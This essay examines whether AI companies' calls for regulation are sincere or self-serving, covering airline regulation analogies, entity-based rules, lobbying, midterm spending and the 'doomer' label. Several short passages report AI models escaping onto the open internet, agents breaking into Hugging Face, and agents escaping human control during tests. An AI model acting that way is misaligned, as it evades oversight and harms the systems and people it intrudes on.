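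Stigler's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board is more damaging to the case for regulation. An airline needed the board's certificate to offer scheduled flights between states. It had to convince the board that the public needed the service, and existing airlines could oppose its application. The board admitted no new trunk carrier, meaning a large national airline, for about 40 years, and Erickson cites that record against Amodei in a Townhall column. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to enter the industry and granted none. Congress opened the market in 1978, and new airlines soon began flying.

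The board decided whether the market had room for another airline. None of the rules in the table would require an AI regulator to make that kind of decision. A different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated safety, and Amodei takes that agency as his model. It continued to certify airlines and aircraft after 1978 without shutting out new airlines, which is fairly good evidence that a safety regulator needn't keep new companies out of a market.

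However, an AI developer is more like an aircraft manufacturer than an airline, which buys aircraft whose manufacturer has already paid to have the design certified. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large airliners. Designing an airliner costs billions of dollars with or without a regulator, so certification is probably not the main reason there are so few manufacturers. Frontier models also cost hundreds of millions or billions to develop, so the market would have few leading companies even if governments did nothing.

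### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, think rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what these developers would have to do, which could range from disclosure to something like the supervision of nuclear power plants.

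They also argue that computing power has become a bad measure of what a model can do. In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Legislators would also find it hard to decide whether training includes failed runs or the computing that produced artificial training data, and companies could adjust their methods to stay under the threshold. Rules like these favour the companies with the most lawyers. Spending is easier to measure, because a company normally knows roughly how much it spends.

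Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that aren't specific to any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. They warn against using dangerous capabilities to trigger regulation, because a developer could then avoid the rules by not looking for those capabilities. That objection applies to the bill to ban superintelligence, at least if companies do their own testing.

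Their proposal is attractive for competition because its $1 billion spending threshold would exempt nearly every start-up. They consider two objections. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They worry more that dangerous capabilities could spread to cheaper models from smaller developers. They admit they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules.

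Banking, one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples of successful regulation by entity, shows that this worry is realistic. Until 2018, American banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest supervision. Congress then raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed the lighter approach in its own review. A regulator that oversees only five to ten companies may also come to depend on them for information and recruits, a risk Ball and Ramakrishnan say little about.

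The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. The computing power of a company's model determines whether the Act covers the company, but revenue and spending determine most of its duties. The Act's large tier starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, an average of about $333 million a year, so it would reach smaller developers than the sample statute would.

### Which measures help whom

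Requiring approval before release is the measure most likely to favour incumbents, especially if the threshold is based on computing power. Licensing has the same effect and could favour them more if officials had wide discretion. Broad duties without a size threshold also favour large companies, as the GDPR did for a time.

Disclosure duties that apply only to companies above a high revenue threshold burden the leading companies, though only slightly. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build its successors would also burden them, because it would mainly bind companies already ahead. A ban on superintelligence would hurt the leading companies most, since they have invested the most in reaching it.

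The effect of emergency powers depends on which company receives the order. Under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for another 90 days on a final finding. The leaders would be the most likely targets because they have the most capable models. In June the government used export controls against Anthropic, one of the leaders, in what Bullock describes as a de facto licensing regime. But a company with several products could survive 135 days without one of them more easily than a start-up could survive without its only model.

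Whether audit requirements would favour the leading companies depends partly on how auditors are licensed. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the FRONTIER Act's use of licensed verifiers because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. But if the government licensed only two or three verifiers, their fees would be high and they would probably serve their largest customers first. Under Illinois's new audit law, AI companies pay auditors who need no licence. Bullock expects these auditors to compete by being undemanding, which would make audits affordable for everyone but nearly useless.

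It is also unclear whether preemption would favour the leading companies. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Following fifty sets of rules is another fixed cost, so a single national law would help a medium-sized company more than Google, as long as the state laws covered that company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly don't cover medium-sized companies, so replacing them with a weaker federal law would mainly help the leaders. On November 19 Trahan announced a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, so the leading companies would still have to obey the strictest state's law.

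## What AI companies have said in public and lobbied for

Each explanation of the calls for regulation predicts different company behavior. If regulation protects the leading companies, they should lobby for strict rules, especially rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. If their warnings are sincere, they should accept rules that bind them, and sometimes give up time or money when no law requires it. If capture mostly means weakening rules, their lobbyists should ask for exemptions, voluntary commitments and preemption. On the distraction account, companies should also accept rules about catastrophe more readily than rules about copyright or electricity bills.

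Some behaviour fits several of these predictions. When Anthropic endorses a disclosure law, it may believe in disclosure, or it may want its rivals to face the same requirements. A company's position is more informative when its interests and its stated fears favour different policies, or when its lobbyists ask for something its chief executive doesn't mention in public.

### The EU AI Act

In September 2022 OpenAI gave European officials a paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. *Time* magazine published the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked American senators for a licensing agency. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for a position similar to the one in OpenAI's paper. They wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that used a model for tasks such as screening job applicants, not on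 the company that built it. This would have moved costs from a few very large developers to thousands of mostly smaller businesses. It would have helped incumbents, which is consistent with the protectionism account, but by sparing them a rule rather than by keeping competitors out.

Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, but took this back within days. The next month, more than 150 executives and researchers, including Yann LeCun of Meta, signed an open letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had also tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

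The French start-up Mistral also lobbied, with help from Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who became its adviser and shareholder. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites O as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. When the EU published a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

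### SB 1047

Andreessen's firm, a16z, campaigned against California's SB 1047 in 2024, calling it a threat to start-ups and open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, though they had a reason to support it if a16z was right that it would entrench the leading companies. Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that the federal government should set safety rules for frontier models and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Meta, like a16z, objected that it would discourage developers from publishing their models.

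Anthropic initially declined to support the bill. It asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to rely mainly on penalties after a disaster, instead of letting the state sue over inadequate precautions. Legislators accepted many of its requests, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. Even the company most associated with regulation had lobbied to weaken the bill, though it may have thought the original was badly designed. Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his own company, xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading laboratories also asked Newsom to sign it, and many of them presumably owned shares in the companies it would have regulated.

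### The 2025 campaign against state laws

OpenAI had told California that safety was a federal matter. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to override state laws, but it didn't ask for a federal law with binding duties to replace them. Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership with the government and argued that burdensome state laws would help China, according to Fortune (2025). States were then considering 741 AI bills. Under the proposal, companies that let federal officials review their models would be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models (Insurance Journal, 2025). In the same document, OpenAI asked for copyright policy that would let it keep training on other people's work. This is roughly what the distraction account predicts, although OpenAI also sought relief from safety laws.

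Google also asked for preemption that month. When House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the moratorium and said that well-designed regulation could speed up progress. A16z favoured a single national rulebook to help start-ups.

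Anthropic opposed the moratorium, but not all preemption. In a statement that October, Amodei wrote that one federal standard would be better than a patchwork of state laws, and that he objected to blocking state laws without offering anything to replace them. Of the large developers, only Anthropic clearly acted as if it wanted some rule to exist. The others acted as predicted by the version of regulatory capture in which companies try to weaken rules.

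### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Anthropic said it supported the bill because frontier developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks, and because the bill spares smaller companies unnecessary burdens. A company that wanted to use compliance paperwork to hold back start-ups would probably not praise an exemption for them.

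OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they followed the EU's code or had an agreement with the federal government. After he signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased because the law created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Representative Matsui (2025) quoted those words in a letter opposing preemption. Meta called the law a positive step. Technology trade groups had lobbied against it, and a16z said it would still entrench the largest companies because it regulated how developers build models.

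During this fight OpenAI served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small non-profit that lobbied for SB 53, an AI safety bill. Calvin accused the company of using its court case against Musk to intimidate critics. Kwon replied that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Whatever the motive, the subpoena is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public support for regulation.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Anthropic's Jack Clark worried in June 2025 that it was too broad and that its fines might hurt smaller companies, although it covered only large developers. Technology companies pressed Governor Hochul to narrow it, and she negotiated amendments that made it similar to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed the amended bill.

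### The federal bills and the White House accord

By 2026 OpenAI was asking for much more. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI released its June blueprint the day after a White House executive order on AI, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint proposed a federal law based on those of California, New York and Illinois, with outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections and no blanket immunity from liability. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought this might be an acceptable bargain if the details were good.

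Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI lobbies for similar laws in one state after another and then asks the federal government to adopt them. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented this as progress towards a common baseline. Illinois was the strictest of the three states because it required audits. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the Illinois bill before the legislature passed it. Calvin, who received the subpoena, told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that OpenAI's support for audits was a pleasant surprise.

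Anthropic's terms for preemption were stricter. In June, it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a proposal by Massachusetts legislators to require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months.

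The first draft of the main federal bill required audits in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted that the audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told Gizmodo that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". A large company could accept quite a demanding federal law that froze state laws if it expected the states to pass stricter ones.

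The sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. Within a week Trahan, one of the sponsors, published *What They're Saying*, which collected praise for the bill from researchers and advocacy groups but from no AI company. TechNet, an association of technology executives, welcomed the conversation in a statement but took no side on the bill. If the Act benefited the leading companies, one might expect them to show more public support, though Trahan's list may not include every supporter, and Yandle's bootleggers also kept quiet about the laws they liked.

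Trade associations let a company support a rule while its representatives fight it. Wei and colleagues found that these groups generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that their largest members may steer them. In May, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but he signed it. The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's assumption that AI would spread faster.

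On September 9, three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wanted the requirements to depend on what a model can do, and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the request included mandatory evaluations before a model's release and resembled rules that the EU had just agreed to scale back.

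The companies got a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

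- systems that monitor a model during training and use, including for attempts to hack other computers
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves, so he treated it as an alternative to a law. Signing required little of Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders had helped to defeat the proposed testing body in August, and may have reduced the pressure for something stricter. The accord was a poor substitute for what Anthropic and OpenAI had requested that month, but refusing to sign would not have produced a law, and Amodei was still asking for one in November.

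Anthropic's lobbying has sometimes displeased both supporters and opponents of regulation. A draft bill written by the company leaked in October, and Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company was on the defensive.

### Two studies of industry influence

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews, and lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

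Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that companies were doing this. One said that developers had not yet made enough money from AI to be thinking about protecting their market, which is no longer true. The other said that the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. The third, a former congressional staffer, predicted that large companies might want to turn what they already do into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match it. OpenAI's 2026 strategy of making existing state laws the national standard closely resembles this.

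Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had built up while discussing the subject, and the other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The researchers counted 249 instances of the mechanisms. About half the articles also contained a justification for the industry's behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it is red tape (15).

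The researchers sorted the justifications into 11 types, all of them reasons for fewer, later or voluntary rules. None is that AI is too dangerous to leave unregulated, the excuse the protectionism account attributes to the industry. This is useful evidence that companies mostly argued for less regulation in those years. It isn't decisive, because the researchers were looking for arguments that excuse capture and may have been less likely to count a call for stricter rules as one.

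The count of 249 is less reliable than it looks. Two people labelled each article independently, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles. They shared at least one label on another 44 and none on 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options, and the pairs later settled their differences, but another team might well settle them differently. The count also depends on which articles are selected, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection and 3 per cent of the Reuters articles.

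The two studies also define capture differently. Wei and colleagues use the term only when industry has brought about a policy that harms the public interest. Birhane and colleagues count reported tactics, whether or not they changed any policy, and say they have not measured how much capture occurs.

### Lobbying budgets and election spending

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, when Meta spent $5.1 million, Google $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, all company records. Those amounts add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group put the total at $7.5 million. The companies' accounting methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, according to Infobae's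 *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

Spending totals are poor evidence of what the companies wanted. An American lobbying disclosure names the bills a company discussed but need not give its position on them, and the totals cover subjects ranging from export controls to tax. Anthropic, which asks for stricter rules than OpenAI does, has outspent it this year. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry. Some of the subjects are still revealing. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that OpenAI lobbied on copyright, oversight of AI safety, and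 antitrust protection for sharing information.

Election spending shows the division more clearly, because the two main groups openly want opposite policies. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour a single, light national framework. Its largest donors include Brockman and the founders of a16z, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its strategy was to run advertisements on popular issues such as immigration, even if they never mentioned AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

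| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against | $15 million for |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported these figures when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The success rates mean little, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost, while Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

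Infobae reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, said all the money was on the side of no regulation. That was wrong in these races, although Meta had separately announced $65 million for state contests. But equal spending doesn't give each side equal influence. A federal law must pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a group trying to stop one needs far fewer legislators on its side than a group trying to pass one. Spending on a candidate is also an unreliable way to gain their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported the kind of state regulation its donors oppose.

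Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with his company's requests. While OpenAI was endorsing audits, its president was paying for a campaign against the politician who wrote a disclosure law. He dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. Anthropic, on the other side, is paying to elect people who will write the rules it must follow, which raises a different suspicion. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) observes that the campaign for stricter regulation has its own problem with transparency.

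### Donors to both sides, and METR

Several donors have funded both warnings about AI and companies that build it. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He also led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors to Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of AI safety research. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025.

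People who expect powerful AI and fear it might reasonably pay for warnings and also back the developer they consider most careful. They might also hope that the warnings lead to laws that raise the value of their shares. The policies sought by the groups they fund help to distinguish these motives. Tallinn signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt to training, which would have hurt Anthropic because it was then trying to catch up with OpenAI. A donor who funded only campaigns for rules that Anthropic already followed would look more suspicious. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, which reduces his personal interest, but the causes it will fund would still gain if the stake rose in value.

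The investors who oppose regulation also have money at stake. A16z has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups, as the Los Angeles Times noted, and it led a large investment in Mistral while European governments were arguing over how to regulate such companies.

Karpf's complaint that Anthropic's investors would end up paying its evaluators applies most obviously to METR, which measures how well models perform long tasks and has examined models for several leading developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and the organisation began inside a research centre founded by another former OpenAI researcher. Donors concerned about AI safety support it, and some of the employees who left the laboratories this autumn went to work there. A critic can fairly say that METR's staff, its donors and many of the people whose models it evaluates belong to one social circle.

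METR replies that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It has also published results that don't suit the companies, which an organisation that existed to advertise AI would be unlikely to do. In a 2025 trial, METR found that 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

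This is a good answer to the charge that companies buy METR's conclusions, but a weaker one to the charge that METR depends on them, because a company can influence an evaluator by deciding what to show it. METR had only about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, and it cautioned that its access had been limited. A legal right to the evidence would make evaluators more independent than a change of donors would.

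### Evidence of sincerity

Warnings about AI are more credible from people with nothing to sell, and some founders of AI companies wrote about its risks before they started those companies. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post, he asked governments to regulate it. Shane Legg discussed the dangers in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Amodei was a lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, though that paper was about accidents rather than extinction.

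These dates make it very unlikely that the executives invented their fears to sell chatbots, but they don't show that the same people's policy requests today are free of self-interest. In his second post, Altman hoped that regulation would slow down the bad developers and speed up the good ones, and by the end of that year he was running a laboratory that he regarded as one of the good ones.

Acts that hurt a company's own business are better evidence of what it believes now. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market. Anthropic also quarrelled with the Pentagon, a valuable customer, over how the military used its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). That dispute had nothing to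 do with holding back competitors. The roughly $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First is weaker evidence, because it is about 0.05 per cent of what the company raised when it sold shares in November.

OpenAI has also made expensive decisions on safety grounds. In September it halted the training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped onto the open internet, and it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. But OpenAI made these decisions after a public embarrassment, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a company worried only about lawsuits and customers might have done the same.

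OpenAI's changes of position are harder to attribute to conviction. Altman asked for licensing in May 2023, while his company was lobbying for lighter duties in Europe. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Sixteen months later OpenAI wanted mandatory evaluations before release. New evidence might explain the last change, since the models had become much more dangerous in the meantime. Politics might also explain it. By then states were passing laws anyway, and the government had used export controls to stop a rival's release, without any law designed for that purpose. Predictable national rules had become more attractive to OpenAI, whose own releases might be blocked next.

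Anthropic has asked for steadily stricter laws since 2025 but has loosened its promises about its own conduct. In March 2023 it wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it now leads the field. In February 2026 it stopped promising to delay dangerous research regardless of what its rivals did. It might have loosened its promises because it thought acting alone was useless, or because it found them too burdensome. The six-week training delay it announced in November goes against this pattern and is the best recent evidence that Anthropic means what it says, because its competitors were free to keep working during those weeks.

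## "Doomer" and other labels, and what an attack on motives can show

It is much quicker to dismiss a warning by calling the speaker a doomer, or by pointing out what they stand to gain, than to collect evidence about a company's conduct.

### From peak oil to climate to AI

"Doomer" spread in the mid-2000s on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production begins to fall. Some forum members expected the decline to destroy industrial civilisation. One of them later changed sides and, writing as "Doctor Doom", described two kinds of doomer in Peak Oil Debunked's *307. CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (2006). Fatalists thought nothing would help, while "powerdowners" looked forward to a new agrarian age. Both groups thought the end of modern life was inevitable, and Bountiful Energy (2010) defined oil doomers by the same belief. Newspapers were using the word by then. Bull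 (2009), in *Meet The Doomers*, quoted the Toronto Star on two survivalists and on the "high priests of the doomer set".

Doctor Doom also made two complaints that opponents of AI regulation make today: that doomsday forecasts had a poor track record, and that the powerdowners had a hidden agenda, a rural utopia with themselves as leaders.

The word reached a wider public through climate change, especially after the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in 2019 that people could no longer prevent a climate catastrophe. Silva (2022), in *Why is climate 'doomism' going viral*, reported on Charles McBryde, a Californian who told his TikTok followers "I am a climate doomer" and asked scientists to give him hope. He later changed his mind and dropped the label. Others never accepted it, and Grist noted that people whom some call doomers might consider themselves realists, preppers or truth-tellers.

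Climate campaigners object to doomers because despair stops people from acting. In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, the climate scientist Michael Mann treats them as an obstacle alongside those who deny the science. Critics of AI doomers usually complain instead that they want governments to do far too much. The older meaning of "doomer" therefore fits AI doomers badly, since those who ask Congress for a law evidently think it might help.

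### One word for incompatible views

In the AI debate, "doomer" can mean someone who thinks human extinction is plausible enough to justify costly precautions, someone who thinks it is probable, or someone who thinks it is inevitable. Hardly anyone prominent in the debate thinks it is inevitable.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it at more than 10 per cent. Both men can hold these views and still expect humanity to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky refuses to give a percentage, but he and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even he isn't a fatalist, because he campaigns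 to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI.

People with similar forecasts also disagree about what to do. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. But Hubinger stayed, saying Anthropic was "trying its best", as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported. Amodei takes the danger seriously but rejects a pause. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy data centres by air strike if they broke international limits on computing. Calling all four doomers makes Hubinger seem answerable for Yudkowsky's proposal.

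People's policy views also don't always follow from their forecasts. Someone may want a pause to protect jobs even though they think extinction is almost impossible. Others may oppose regulation because they expect governments to make matters worse, even if they think extinction is likely.

Some definitions also include a motive. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt defined a doomer in 2023 as someone who, among other things, invents extinction scenarios, has no evidence for them and wants money from frightened people. Under that definition, calling someone a doomer assumes they have no evidence, which is what needs to be proved. Her list of people responsible for the panic began with Sam Altman. Gary Marcus, who has since used the word against others, had asked whether worrying about misinformation made him a doomer, and she said it didn't.

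### The 2023 argument over the word

In 2023, users of an online forum popular with people worried about AI argued over whether to stop saying "doomer". The post that began the discussion objected that the word turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks extinction is likely can change their mind when the evidence changes, but treating doomers as a group gives them and their opponents sides to be loyal to. The post also complained that outsiders had imposed the word, often as an insult, and that nobody agreed on what it meant. Its author had assumed a doomer was someone who put the chance of doom above about 80 per cent, but people at a party gave several other answers when asked.

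Some people who replied defended the word "doomer", or at least the need for some label. One critic pointed out that the group was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, and that others needed a name for it. Its members had once called themselves the AI safety community. Yudkowsky then dropped that name because he thought it had come to cover unrelated work, and proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few people adopted. The critic preferred being rude to being inaccurate, and promised to switch if the group chose a better name.

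The post's own suggestion, "AI pessimist", is too broad because it would put Yudkowsky in the same group as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are very pessimistic about AI but scornful of predictions of extinction. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has proposed terms based on probability, from "AGI-wary" for people who put the risk at around 2 to 20 per cent to "AGI-grim" for those who put it above 80 per cent. These terms are clearer, but they have not caught on.

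The critic was right that a political programme needs a name. But the programme is a set of policies, so "supporters of a pause" or "supporters of licensing" would describe its backers more accurately than "doomer", which describes a mood. According to the post, the length of these phrases is an advantage because it makes talking about people instead of arguments slightly harder.

### Jensen Huang and the doomers

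"Doomer" isn't always an insult. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) used "AI doomers" as an ordinary description when it explained that recent misbehaviour by AI agents was partly what doomers had long feared. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, uses the word with more hostility. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reported that in January he said respected people had done "a lot of damage" by painting a "doomer narrative", and that chief executives who ask for regulation are "deeply conflicted". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'* recorded that when an interviewer asked whether those requests were regulatory capture, Huang said he didn't know, and that he granted much of what doomers say is sensible.

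His position has since hardened. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts his August advice that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control with his September claim that AI had no chance of ending the world by 2030. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes his explanation of why AI executives issue such warnings: it "makes no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He added that he didn't know what their motives were. His inference fails if a sincere company can fear AI but keep building it, like companies A and B in the earlier example.

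Huang made a better argument to the podcaster Ezra Klein when he said of Hinton's estimates, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton more or less agrees. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) points out that he has called such figures a "wild guess". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) likewise argues that Hubinger's 10 per cent sounds authoritative but has no data behind it. The lack of data is a good reason not to treat the number as a measurement, and an equally good reason to distrust Huang's zero.

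He also told Klein that the doomers' track record was "literally horrible". Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by noting that humanity is still here, because nobody would be alive to see the forecast come true. The doomers' smaller predictions are easier to score, and events this year have supported the warning that AI agents would escape human control during tests.

Huang has his own interest, since Nvidia sells more chips when AI develops quickly. He has also suggested that some talk of doom is meant to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry, yet five days after the Klein interview appeared, Nvidia released software to stop AI agents from going rogue. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, observes that protection against such agents would also increase demand for chips, so Nvidia could profit from alarm about AI as well as from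 reassurance.

### Labels for the other side

People who take the danger seriously also use insulting labels. Futrelle's article appeared under a headline about "AI risk deniers", and a participant in the 2023 forum debate thought critics might answer that such name-calling had started the quarrel. "Denier" recalls people who reject climate science, which rests on many measurements. The word is fair for someone who denies that agents broke into Hugging Face, but not for someone who doubts a forecast that Hinton himself calls a guess.

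| Label | Whom it describes | What it implies | Do they use it themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | People who fear a catastrophe | Despair or fanaticism | Seldom in AI; some did over oil and climate |
| AI risk denier | People who dismiss the danger | The evidence is settled | No |
| Accelerationist | People who want faster development | Speed is good in itself | Some do, proudly |
| Decel | People who want slower development | Hostility to progress | Rarely, except as a joke |
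| Fearmonger | People who give warnings | The fear is unjustified, and perhaps insincere | No |

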